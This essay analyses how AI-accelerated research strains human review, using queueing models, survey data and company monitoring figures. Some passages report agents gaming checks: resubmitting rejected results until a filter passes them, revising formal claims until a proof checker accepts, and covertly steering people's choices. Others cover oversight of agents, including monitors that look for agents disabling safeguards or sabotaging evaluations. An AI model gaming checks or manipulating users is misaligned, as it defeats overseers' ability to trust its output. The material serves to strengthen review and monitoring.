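In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI research at Anthropic had sped up. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October. The team reviewed internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

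The estimate is quite uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's overall range at roughly 1.3 to 3. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers that are quick to check, so it is less informative about research in which a person must spend hours judging each result.

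METR's tentative view is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Tadepalli disputes the 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, which gives a company reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share below 50%. The two positions are partly compatible, because the compute that runs experiments is different from the compute that trains the final model. They differ on what counts as AI's contribution, since the company may have bought the extra computing power because AI made its researchers faster.

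Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is compatible with the code review bottleneck that Anthropic describes, because a slow stage can reduce the gain from faster agents without stopping the acceleration. Under Amdahl's law, output keeps rising until it nears the ceiling, and the ceiling rises whenever AI takes over part of the review.

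### From output per person to progress

A gain in one person's output shrinks at several points before it becomes a gain in progress. In Kwa's estimates for Anthropic, if half of a researcher's time used to go to coding, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person. He considers about 2.5 more realistic, because AI probably speeds up important code less than routine code. Others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

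Research also needs computing power to run experiments. Kwa and Tadepalli both use a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, 2.8 times as much effective labour makes progress only 1.8 times as fast. If the same formula applied to the example group, the 3.6-fold gain from making generation ten times faster would roughly double its rate of progress. The fivefold ceiling would fall to 2.4-fold, and the 1.25-fold ceiling for a fixed group of reviewers would fall to 1.13-fold.

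Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers a much larger gain per researcher from METR's twofold estimate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must more than double for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she assumes that algorithmic progress is two to three times as fast. She treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, so she squares that figure to get an increase in labour of about four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settles on about ten times. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress takes only about 3.5 times as much labour. Most of the difference comes from Cotra's separate treatment of training compute and her allowance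 for harder ideas.

Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which Cotra notes is close to her estimate. Such reports deserve caution because, as Kwa recalls, developers in an earlier METR study believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

If researchers work ten times as fast, and tasks cannot replace one another, then the work that AI has not sped up must have taken less than a tenth of their time before. The example group could not achieve such a gain with two-hour reviews, because review used to take a fifth of its human time. Human review may have been a smaller part of the work at Anthropic from the start, since benchmark scores and test suites settle many questions quickly. Or people there may now spend much less time checking each result. An estimate based on benchmarks does not show which explanation is correct.

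## How overload makes reviewers check less or withdraw

The models so far mostly hold the depth of review fixed, so in them too much work makes results wait. But reviewers can also shorten a queue by spending less time on each result. This can happen without a new policy, because a reviewer who sees six more results waiting tends to read the current one a little faster.

The example group could review all 60 of its weekly results by spending 40 minutes on each instead of two hours. Suppose 30% of results contain a serious error, a two-hour review finds 90% of those errors, and each minute of review finds the same share of the remaining errors. A 40-minute review then finds about 54% of the errors. If reviewers still accept the same share of sound results, their week changes as follows.

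| | 20 results, 2 hours each | 60 results, 40 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Results with a serious error | 6 | 18 |
| Errors that reviewers find | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Errors that escape | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| Sound results accepted | 7.4 | 22.2 |
| All results accepted | 8 | 30.6 |

The backlog would stop growing and accepted output would almost quadruple, but more than a quarter of the accepted results would be wrong, up from about one in thirteen. The group might not notice this increase. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, and reviewers would find more errors each week than before, while missing 14 times as many as before.

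### When it pays to skip a review

Bartolucci and Vivo work out how much a reviewer should check when time spent on one AI draft delays everything else in the queue. After a quick look, the reviewer judges that the draft contains an error with probability π. An escaped error costs K. An hour of reviewer time costs θ (theta), which includes the delay to other work. Review removes errors at the rate κ, as in their waiting-time model. The reviewer then chooses the review time r that minimises

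θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The first term is the cost of the review and the second is the expected cost of an error that survives it. A little more review costs θ per hour and reduces the expected loss at the rate κKπe^(−κr), so the reviewer should stop when the two are equal. At the very start of the review, the second rate is κKπ. If even that is less than θ, the review isn't worth starting. The reviewer therefore skips every draft with

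π < θ ÷ (κK)

For a riskier draft, the best review time is (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ). Substituting this into the error probability gives a remaining risk of exactly θ/(κK), however risky the draft was at first. The threshold therefore determines both which drafts reviewers check and how much risk remains in those drafts after review.

The queue affects this threshold through θ. In the model,

θ = c_w λ³q ÷ [2C(C − λτ)²]

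where c_w is the cost of one task waiting for an hour, q is the average squared human time per task, and C − λτ is the team's spare capacity. If nothing else changes, halving the spare capacity quadruples θ, and with it the threshold. Reviewers don't need to calculate any of this. They only need to feel that other work is waiting.

### What happens when drafts get riskier

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two teams that each receive 0.75 drafts an hour and differ only in how often those drafts are risky. The threshold rises from about 0.11 with the ordinary mix to 0.33 with the riskier one. They report the thresholds, utilisation and waits in this table, and the other figures follow from their settings.

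| | Ordinary mix | Riskier mix |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that contain an error | 40% | 69% |
| Risk below which reviewers skip a draft | 10.6% | 32.9% |
| Drafts skipped | 25% | 10% |
| Average review time per draft | 32 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Drafts that leave with an error | 9% | 32% |
| Utilisation | 50% | 62% |
| Average wait | 45 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |

Reviewers spend less time per draft when more of the drafts are wrong. For a draft with a 50% chance of an error, the optimal review time falls from 46 minutes to 13. Reviewers also skip fewer drafts, so a manager who counted only skipped drafts would think review had improved. But with the old threshold, reviewers would have skipped fewer than 2% of the riskier drafts.

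Both teams are far below full load, so review can deteriorate well before a backlog becomes obvious, at least if waiting is as bad as the example assumes. The example has more than one self-consistent solution. Bartolucci and Vivo report the least congested one, and the threshold is even higher in the others.

The weakest assumption is probably that K stays fixed as the queue grows. Part of the cost of an escaped error is repair time, and in the model the same busy team does the repairs, at 1.5 hours each on average. Those hours become more expensive along with review hours. If the reviewer counts them at the same price θ, and K covers only the other costs, the threshold becomes

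θ ÷ [κ(K + θμ_R)]

where μ_R is the average repair time. At the example's two values of θ, this threshold rises from about 0.08 to 0.17 instead of from 0.11 to 0.33, and it can never exceed a third, however long the queue gets. Reviewers who have to repair what they miss have less reason to skim. Many don't, because the error turns up months later on someone else's desk.

The model also assumes that a glance at a draft gives some idea of its risk. If all drafts looked equally polished, reviewers would have no basis for choosing which to check. They would spend equal time checking each draft until θ passed a critical value, and above that value they would check none.

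### Evidence from patents, hospitals and code

Patent examiners provide some of the best evidence that less time means weaker review. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual US examiners through their promotions. The patent office allots fewer hours per application after each promotion, and an examiner who rises from grade GS-7 to GS-14 ends up with roughly half as many. According to Naito, examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotion, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

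Comparing examiners with their own earlier work rules out the possibility that lenient examiners happen to be the ones given less time. Promoted examiners are also more experienced, which could explain why they search less, but experience alone should not make their patents less valid. The study concerns allotted time rather than a visible queue, so it supports only half of the argument and doesn't show that people speed up when work piles up.

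KC and Terwiesch (2009) used hospital records to study the effects of workload in *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety*. When load rose by 20%, staff who moved patients took 30 seconds less per trip. When load rose by 10%, heart and chest surgery patients went home two days sooner. Long periods of heavy load slowed the work down again. In surgery, a 10% increase in this sustained overwork was associated with a 2% increase in the likelihood of death.

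These findings conflict with the waiting-time formulas, which treat the speed of work as fixed. A review queue under pressure may be shorter than the formulas predict at first, because reviewers hurry, and longer later, because they tire. Working faster isn't always harmful, since some patients may have been staying longer than they needed to, and some two-hour reviews may also take longer than they need to.

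Evidence on software is more mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* includes an analysis of public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged changes written by AI agents received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. It should have risen if overload were steadily reducing review everywhere.

But the study counts any human review, however brief. It also reports that 40.1% of agents' changes were reviewed only by the developer who had launched the agent, whereas 21.5% of human changes had no reviewer except their author. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. The study cites contrary findings by Yu and colleagues, who followed the same reviewers over time and saw approvals rise and comments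 become rarer. Both trends can occur together if more projects require a human to approve agents' changes while each reviewer approves them more readily.

Scientific publishing shows similar signs. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR's 2026 conference were written entirely by AI. He also cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, contained at least two references that were probably invented. Checking whether a reference exists takes a minute or two, so reviewers evidently skip even quick checks. Neither figure proves that overload is the reason, because a reviewer with only one paper can be careless too.

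### How much agent activity people read

Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agent sessions a week as potentially harmful, according to Pistillo and colleagues, whose data come mostly from AI companies' own reports. After AI further filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

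OpenAI's escalation rate is also low. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which people then reviewed, and many of those conversations were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. None of the real conversations triggered an alert of the highest severity. Pistillo and colleagues put the escalated share at 0.001% to 0.01%.

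Anthropic can't feasibly have people read everything, since the flagged transcripts alone would take more than 400 full-time reviewers, even at ten minutes each. Reviewing a small share is acceptable if the automated filters pass on the right 50, but Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps. OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is somewhat reassuring, but this comparison can't reveal problems that both missed.

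Such a small team would also struggle in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, the team would need almost two years to read them, though it could presumably work faster in a crisis.

### Monitoring and quality review

These percentages concern monitoring for misbehaviour, such as an agent disabling a safeguard or sabotaging an evaluation. They provide little evidence about whether people check the quality of research, because an agent can reach a wrong conclusion without misbehaving, and a monitor that looks for harmful actions isn't designed to flag such errors.

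The denominators also differ. If the example group's 60 weekly results came from 6,000 agent sessions, reviewers could read every result in full and still read almost none of the transcripts. The companies publish much less about quality review, although Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning from Anthropic that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argue that competition will push companies to drop the remaining human steps, since keeping each one becomes a greater disadvantage as agents take over the rest. That disadvantage is greatest if companies believe that an early lead could become permanent. Reviewers who fall behind then have to choose between approving work they haven't properly examined and letting other agents review it.

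Competition still gives a company reason to keep any quality review that saves more time than it takes, because merging faulty code or trusting a wrong experiment would set it back against its rivals. Companies are more likely to cut monitoring, because much of the harm from an agent that escapes control would fall on the public. In Bartolucci and Vivo's terms, a company that counts only its own losses uses too small a K, so its threshold for checking is too high.

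Pistillo and colleagues also acknowledge that people still set the broad research directions and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Their prediction that companies will hand these over too is based on incentives.

### When reviewers withdraw

Volunteers can also respond to bad working conditions by reviewing less or not at all. Achim models this for journals and finds that, beyond some point, making research easier to produce can reduce both the time reviewers offer and the amount of verified knowledge. This can happen even if the number of researchers stays the same and editors make the best possible decisions.

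In the model, researchers know how good their work is but editors don't. Editors see only a submission's *scope*, meaning how ambitious and elaborate it is, and use that to decide how deeply to review it. This works as long as imitating an ambitious paper takes weak researchers more effort than the deeper review is worth to them. Suppose the deeper review is worth 3 units to a weak researcher, but producing the extra scope takes 5 units of effort. The researcher won't add the scope unless something reduces the effort below 3 units, as AI would if it cut the effort to 1.

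The editor can respond by demanding still more scope, but reviewing it takes more time. Achim proves that maintaining a fixed difference between the rewards for strong and weak papers eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows. The editor therefore has to narrow the difference. Strong papers then get less scrutiny than they deserve and weak ones get more, so an hour of reviewing establishes less knowledge on average.

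Reviewers in the model care about that average. They supply T hours in total, up to the point where

cost of one more hour = φ × V/T

Here V is the total value of the knowledge that review establishes, and φ (phi) is how much reviewers care about their contribution. When V/T falls, they review for fewer hours, which reduces V further. Suppose the cost of an extra hour rises in proportion to T, and V grows with the square root of T. If worse screening cuts the value of the knowledge from a fixed number of hours by 10%, reviewers cut their hours by about 7%, which increases the total loss to about 13%.

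This conclusion depends heavily on whether editors can observe quality directly. If they could, reviewer time and verified knowledge would stay the same or rise as papers became easier to produce. Achim supports his assumption that they cannot by citing a finding by Kusumegi and colleagues, which suggests that polish, at least, has become a poor guide to quality. More sophisticated writing was associated with a lower chance of publication among papers written with the help of language models, but with a higher chance among papers written without them.

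Other assumptions are more doubtful. In the model, AI reduces the effort of producing research but not of reviewing it, which leaves out tools that help reviewers. The model's reviewers respond to the average value of their work, while real ones also review out of duty, for their reputation or because a conference requires it. Achim also treats authors and reviewers as separate people. He notes that the effect would be stronger if they were the same people, since easier production would also tempt reviewers to write more papers.

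Achim's main result also applies only once production is cheap enough. Beyond that point, reviewer time and verified knowledge do not rise, but they may level off rather than fall. He proves a continuing decline only under further conditions. He does not fit the model to data, and the number of accepted review invitations in Silverchair's figures did not fall. Even if verified knowledge fell, society might still be better off, because research would cost less to produce.

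### How authors respond

Weaker checking gives authors less reason to be careful. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* models an author who divides one unit of effort between being right and looking right. A share q of claims gets a proper check, and superficial signals such as polish decide the rest. If the author puts effort e into being right, the payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

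where f is the return on sound work and γ (gamma) is how well polish pays when nobody checks. The best choice satisfies f′(e) = (1 − q)γ. Suppose f(e) = 2e − e² and γ is 1.5. If every claim gets a proper check, the author puts all the effort into being right. If only a third do, as in the example group with agents, that share drops to a half. If AI then makes polish twice as effective, it drops to zero.

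The direction of this effect is plausible, although the total collapse in the example depends on the numbers chosen, and real authors have other motives, including curiosity and fear of embarrassment. The effect also connects with Bartolucci and Vivo's result, because careless authors submit a riskier mix of drafts, which raises the threshold for checking and gives authors more to gain from carelessness.

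Begeman describes a similar cycle in software, where authors have practical reasons to do things that lengthen the queue. While a change waits for review, its author starts another one. The waiting change goes stale and needs an update and another review. If review takes three days whatever the size of the change, authors combine small changes into one large one. Rushed reviewers approve faulty code, and the fixes need review too. Begeman bases this explanation on experience, without measurements. He adds that the cycle also runs in reverse, so a modest cut in load could help more than it first appears.

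### When skipping review is right

Some work doesn't need much review. Begeman suggests merging routine updates and generated documentation automatically, giving low-risk changes a quick look, and saving full review for code that handles money, logins or data. If a product has no users, developers can merge even large changes unchecked, because a mistake harms nobody and they can throw the code away.

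The threshold formula supports this. With the ordinary mix in Bartolucci and Vivo's example, the threshold θ is 0.426 and the penalty for an escaped error, κ, is 2. If the penalty were 0.2, the threshold would exceed 1 and no draft would be worth reviewing. If it were 20, reviewers should check every draft with more than about a 1% chance of an error.

The same reasoning can even justify the example group's 40-minute reviews. Skimming produces 14.8 more sound results a week and lets through 7.8 more errors, so it is worthwhile if an escaped error does less damage than about 1.9 sound results are worth. That may well be true of exploratory experiments that someone will repeat anyway, but it is unlikely for a lemma that fifty other proofs use or a safety test that determines whether a company releases a model.

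Naito rejects the related argument that weak oversight is acceptable as long as AI makes fewer mistakes than people. He says that where errors do severe harm, the total number of failures matters more than the rate. If agents halved the example group's error rate while raising its output 3.75-fold, the number of faulty results would almost double. But the number of sound results would rise even more, so his objection is strongest where no amount of useful output makes up for a single failure.

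Sorting work by risk also requires someone to judge the risk correctly. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that a fixed threshold is easy to exploit, because an attacker who knows what gets little scrutiny can make a harmful change look just safe enough to escape review. They suggest adding some random checks, which would also let honest reviewers estimate how many errors the skipped work contains.

### Signs that review has eroded

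A log of arrivals and completions won't show that reviewers are checking less, because both look healthier when reviewers skim. The most likely signs are shorter reviews, more approvals and fewer substantive comments, though each also has a harmless explanation.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | A way to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer minutes per review | Tools have improved, or results are simpler | Compare results of the same kind and size |
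| A higher acceptance share | Agents' work has improved | Count escaped errors per accepted result |
| Fewer substantive comments | There is less to criticise | Ask a second person to review a sample in depth |

In the example at the start of this section, the acceptance share would rise from 40% to 51% as reviews got shorter. A group that saw both changes in the same month, just after a jump in submissions, should suspect overload before concluding that its agents have improved. It should also check whether reviewers still spend longer on large or risky results. If a one-line correction and a new statistical method both get ten minutes, reviewers have probably stopped adjusting their effort to the risk.

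*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* notes that automated comments can make review look more thorough than it is, so a group that measures scrutiny by counting comments should count only those that people write. Approvals are even weaker evidence of scrutiny. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

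### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant known errors and count how many they catch. Pistillo and colleagues point to precedents in other fields. US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples for which the regulator knows the correct results but the laboratories don't. Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

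They propose measuring the share of planted flaws that gets past the monitor and reviewers together. Testing the two separately can mislead, because flaws that the monitor misses may never reach a reviewer. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of flaws and passes them to reviewers, who recognise 90% of those. Together they catch 72%, and better reviewers could raise that to 80% at most.

The example group could plant one faulty result among the 20 it reviews each week. This would use 5% of its review capacity and reduce its output by about 0.4 accepted results a week. After 20 weeks, reviewers who still spent two hours on each result would have caught about 18 of the 20 planted errors, while reviewers who had cut this to 40 minutes would have caught about 11. The test would almost certainly reveal a drop that large. To reliably detect a drop in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, the group would need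 about 200 planted errors before the drop and another 200 after it, which is too many for a small group.

The planted errors should resemble the mistakes agents make, such as code that runs but implements the wrong method. Errors that are easy to spot, such as a missing chart or a misspelt variable, would make reviewers look better than they are. Someone also has to list the planted errors and remove them before anyone builds on the results. Even a well-designed test probably overstates how much reviewers catch, as Pistillo and colleagues note, because people who suspect a test pay closer attention.

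## Getting more accepted results from the same reviewer hours

A group whose reviewers are fully occupied can still raise its output without hiring anyone. The number of results it accepts is

accepted results per week = (reviewer hours per week ÷ hours per review) × acceptance share

For the example group with agents, this gives (40 ÷ 2) × 40% = 8. The number of results generated isn't in the equation, because reviewers already have more than they can read. The group can change the other three quantities.

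| Change | Reviewer hours | Hours per review | Acceptance share | Accepted per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2 | 40% | 8 |
| Better evidence with each result | 40 | 1.5 | 40% | 10.7 |
| A filter before review | 40 | 2 | 56% | 11.2 |
| Evidence and filter | 40 | 1.5 | 56% | 14.9 |
| Evidence, filter and 12 hours per reviewer | 48 | 1.5 | 56% | 17.9 |

The filter removes half of the results that reviewers would reject and 5% of those they would accept. The gains multiply, so the three changes together raise output by a factor of 2.2. Review would still be the constraint, because about 41 results a week would pass the filter and reviewers could read only 32.

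The equation counts all accepted results, correct or not, so a group that tries any of these measures has to keep counting escaped errors.

### Evidence packages

A reviewer who receives only a finished result has to work out how the author got there. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author has to lay out the evidence only once, whereas otherwise everyone who checks the work has to reconstruct it. If an author spends an hour on this and saves three referees half an hour each, the net saving is half an hour. In the example group each result has only one reviewer, but the preparation is still worthwhile if an agent does it.

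Most reviewers want more evidence than passing tests. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners about a code change that had passed its automated tests. If the change was described as reorganising code without altering its behaviour, 52% would probably accept it without further explanation from a person, but only 20% would from an AI. The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the true gap may be smaller. Respondents wanted evidence that fits the risk. For a database change, one asked for the query plan, the size of the table in the test and a note on how to undo the change.

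Research claims need something similar, because a tool may have checked something other than the claim in the paper. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes settling the list of claims before any tool runs. Each check is then labelled by strength, such as a general proof or a test on examples, and what was checked is translated literally back into words. A reviewer can then see at once if a "verified" identity was tested on only two numbers. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes that machines check whether the parts of a submission fit together and whether its main claims reproduce, so that experts can concentrate on significance and novelty.

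Meta has built a package of this kind for code, which Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Code Review to Code Critique*. It infers what the developer wanted, measures how far the agent's code departs from that, and ranks the parts of the change that most need a person's attention. In about 90% of 112 responses, engineers endorsed the summaries of intent. The ranking is much weaker, since in changes with a known problem, the top five suggestions included the location of a real defect only about 10% of the time. That was three times better than Meta's earlier AI reviewer, but someone who read only the highlighted code would miss most defects.

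Studies disagree on whether evidence saves time. In the user study in *HANSEL* (2026), people checked web-browsing agents' answers faster and opened fewer pages when they had interactive evidence, though the comparison covers only the 88 trials in which they reached the right answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that every form of AI assistance made people slower at checking facts. Evidence slowed them a good deal, perhaps because they followed the links. If a package lengthened the example group's reviews to 2.5 hours, the group's output would fall to 6.4 accepted results a week, the same as before it had agents. A group should time a few dozen reviews with and without the package before requiring it from everyone.

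A polished package can also lead reviewers to check less, even when it hasn't reduced the checking they need to do. If the example group's reviewers stopped half an hour early, they would miss about 18% of serious errors instead of 10%, on the same assumptions as in the 40-minute example. Escaped errors would rise from 0.6 to 1.4 a week. Meta's experience gives some reason for concern. It lets authors review and merge certain changes themselves when the automated signals look good, and developers later reverted 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. Both rates are low, teams chose whether to take part, and Meta has traced no defects to the self-reviewed changes, so the difference may not mean much.

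### Filtering before review

The simplest filter requires a result to pass its own tests before a person looks at it. Two-thirds of the practitioners surveyed by Rahman, Alam and colleagues already require this of AI-written changes. A stronger filter uses AI to look for errors. It can reject a result or pass it on, but only a person can accept it.

Of the example group's 60 weekly results, reviewers would accept 24 and reject 36 if they had time to read them all. The filter removes 18 of the bad ones and, on average, 1.2 of the good ones. That leaves 40.8 results, of which 22.8 (56%) are good.

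The filter raises the number of good results accepted each week from 8 to 11.2 out of 24, even though it discards 1.2 by mistake. A good result's chance of acceptance rises from 33% to 47% because reviewers had time to reach only a third of them before. A filter that never discarded a good result would raise output only slightly further, to 11.4, and one that discarded 20% of them would still give 10.3. The benefit disappears only if the filter discards good results at the same rate as bad ones.

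Losing good results to the filter matters much more when reviewers have time to spare. Before the group used agents, it could review all 16 of its weekly results, so the same filter would have cut accepted results from 6.4 to 6.1 a week and saved hours the group didn't need. Losses also matter when other results can't replace the ones lost, such as a correct proof of a famous conjecture, which may turn up only once. Even if the average loss is 5%, it could be much higher among unusual results if the filter rejects unfamiliar methods as errors.

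### One-sided verification

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, designed a filter for this situation. They first limit the share of valid solutions that the filter may reject, then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. The number of reviews that people must do for each valid solution they find is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) ÷ [p(1 − FNR)]

where p is the share of solutions that are valid, TNR (the true negative rate) is the share of invalid solutions that the filter rejects, and FNR (the false negative rate) is the share of valid ones it rejects. This is the reciprocal of the acceptance share if reviewers judge correctly. For the example group, the filter reduces it from 2.5 reviews to 1.8. The saving is greater when valid solutions are rare. If only 5% were valid, the same filter would cut the number of reviews from 20 to 11, and one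 that rejected 90% of invalid solutions would cut it to 3.

The OSVerify system separates finding a possible error from deciding whether it is real. A proposer searches the whole solution, then its halves and quarters, and lists everything that might be wrong. A validator examines each alleged error 16 times, each time judging it imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The filter rejects a solution if the validator judges any one error serious in enough of its 16 checks.

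Checking a specific claimed error should be easier than judging a whole proof. On research-level problems, the same language model ranked a bad case below a good one 90% of the time when it judged specific claimed errors, but 68% of the time when it judged whole solutions. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* cites evidence that AI systems that write ordinary-looking reviews can be largely insensitive to faulty reasoning.

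Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on three sets of mathematical solutions whose validity was already known. They compared it with a simpler filter that asks a model 16 times whether the whole solution is valid and counts the votes. The table shows results for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b when each filter could reject at most 5% of valid solutions.

| Benchmark | Invalid and valid solutions | Invalid ones rejected by voting | Invalid ones rejected by OSVerify | Fewer invalid solutions for people to review |
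|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (undergraduate competition) | 58 and 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 52% |
| Hard2Verify (competition level) | 163 and 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 50% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 59 and 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 34% |

The average reduction is 46%. Training the validator on examples of serious and harmless errors raised it to 57%. Both figures compare OSVerify with the voting filter, and the reduction is larger compared with no filter.

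Accepted output rises by less than these percentages suggest, because reviewers also spend time on valid results. With the research-level figures, and again losing 5% of good results, the example group would accept 9.9 results a week with the voting filter and 12.0 with OSVerify, a 21% gain from a 34% cut in invalid solutions.

The test sets are small, especially for measuring how many valid solutions the filter wrongly rejects. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid solutions, so a 5% limit on wrong rejections allows only one. Nie and colleagues also chose the cut-off for rejection on the same solutions they used to measure performance, which inflates the results for both filters. In a fairer check, they set the cut-off using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none of either. Two wrong rejections in 50 are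 compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 14%.

Some OSVerify experiments deliberately used older, weaker models to imitate problems that are too hard for the model checking them. With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it checked, and experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after correction. A filter that discarded every paper with a serious error would have thrown away 11 useful results, so it is better to return a rejected result with the error marked.

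### How agents defeat a filter

Agents can repair results that are returned to them, but they can also keep resubmitting until something gets through. Suppose they submit each result up to three times, rewording it after each rejection, and the filter judges each version independently. The filter would then pass 87.5% of bad results instead of 50%. The acceptance share would fall from 56% to 43% and accepted output from 11.2 to 8.6, eliminating almost all of the filter's benefit.

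This can happen without any intent to deceive. Eigner and colleagues describe agents that revise a formal statement until the proof checker accepts it, and may end up proving something different from the original claim. A group can detect the problem by comparing how often reviewers accept results that passed the filter on the first attempt and results that passed on the third. If reviewers accept far fewer of the latter, the agents are learning to satisfy the filter rather than fixing errors.

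Filters based on surface features are the easiest to exploit. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* tried to predict whether developers would merge a code change, using its initial submission. The lengths of the description and title were among the strongest predictors, and an agent can easily lengthen both. The best model ranked a merged change above a rejected one only about 68% of the time. Its accuracy of 92% was barely better than assuming that developers merge everything.

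The example group can measure how many good results its filter loses, without spending any reviewer hours, by running the filter on results that reviewers accepted before the filter existed. At eight a week, three months of records would supply about 100. To be 90% confident of losing no more than 5% of good results, the group would have to set the cut-off so that the filter rejects at most one of those 100. It would need to repeat the test when its agents change, because new agents make different mistakes.

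### Protected reviewing time

Reviewers can also spend more hours reviewing if their managers protect that time from meetings and other work. Two more hours each would add 1.6 accepted results a week without the evidence packages and the filter, and 3.0 with them, which is a reason to put those in place first.

The gain depends on reviewers staying alert. Naito distinguishes the most that reviewers could do from their effective capacity, which may be lower when they are tired or overloaded. If the longer week made each review take 20% longer, there would be no extra output. The added hours also take time from other work, and in many research groups the best reviewers are the people who decide what to work on next.

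### What reviewers at Microsoft found helpful

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked code reviewers at a large software company how AI had changed their work and what had helped. They don't name the company, but three of them work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research there as an intern. They interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review loads. They then emailed 28,130 people who had recently commented on code, and 2,590 gave usable answers between 29 July and 21 August 2026. The median respondent spent 6–10 hours a week on review, about the same as the example group's reviewers do.

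Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. The table shows some of the specific problems.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer feels pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review is less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
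| The description lacks necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code is subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author cannot explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Descriptions have improved, perhaps because AI now writes many of them, but authors more often fail to understand what they submit. One interviewee complained that "they don't look at the code they're producing". Another had tried to coach an author's AI through a series of review comments, which the author did little more than pass on.

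Survey respondents were less critical of authors than the interviewees were. Of the respondents, 31% said authors now ignored comments less, and 24% said they ignored them more. Answers were similar for repeated mistakes and lack of respect for reviewers' time. Newman and colleagues think the interviewees' heavy review loads may explain part of the difference. The people who review the most may see the worst submissions.

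Respondents also chose the two most helpful strategies from those they had used or seen. These are nine of the fourteen on the list.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
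| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready before anyone requests review | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| More people or hours go to review | 31% | 11% |
| The company offers training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |
| Better tools decide which changes need review first | 17% | 8% |

The most popular strategies fit the output equation well. Authors who check their own work first should raise the acceptance share and shorten reviews, and explaining their intent should shorten reviews further. But the ranking favours common strategies, since nobody could choose one they had never seen. Roughly four in five of those who knew of training sessions put them in their top two, while about two-thirds of those who knew of self-review did the same for it. The figure for training may overstate its value, because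 people who had seen only one or two strategies had little to choose from.

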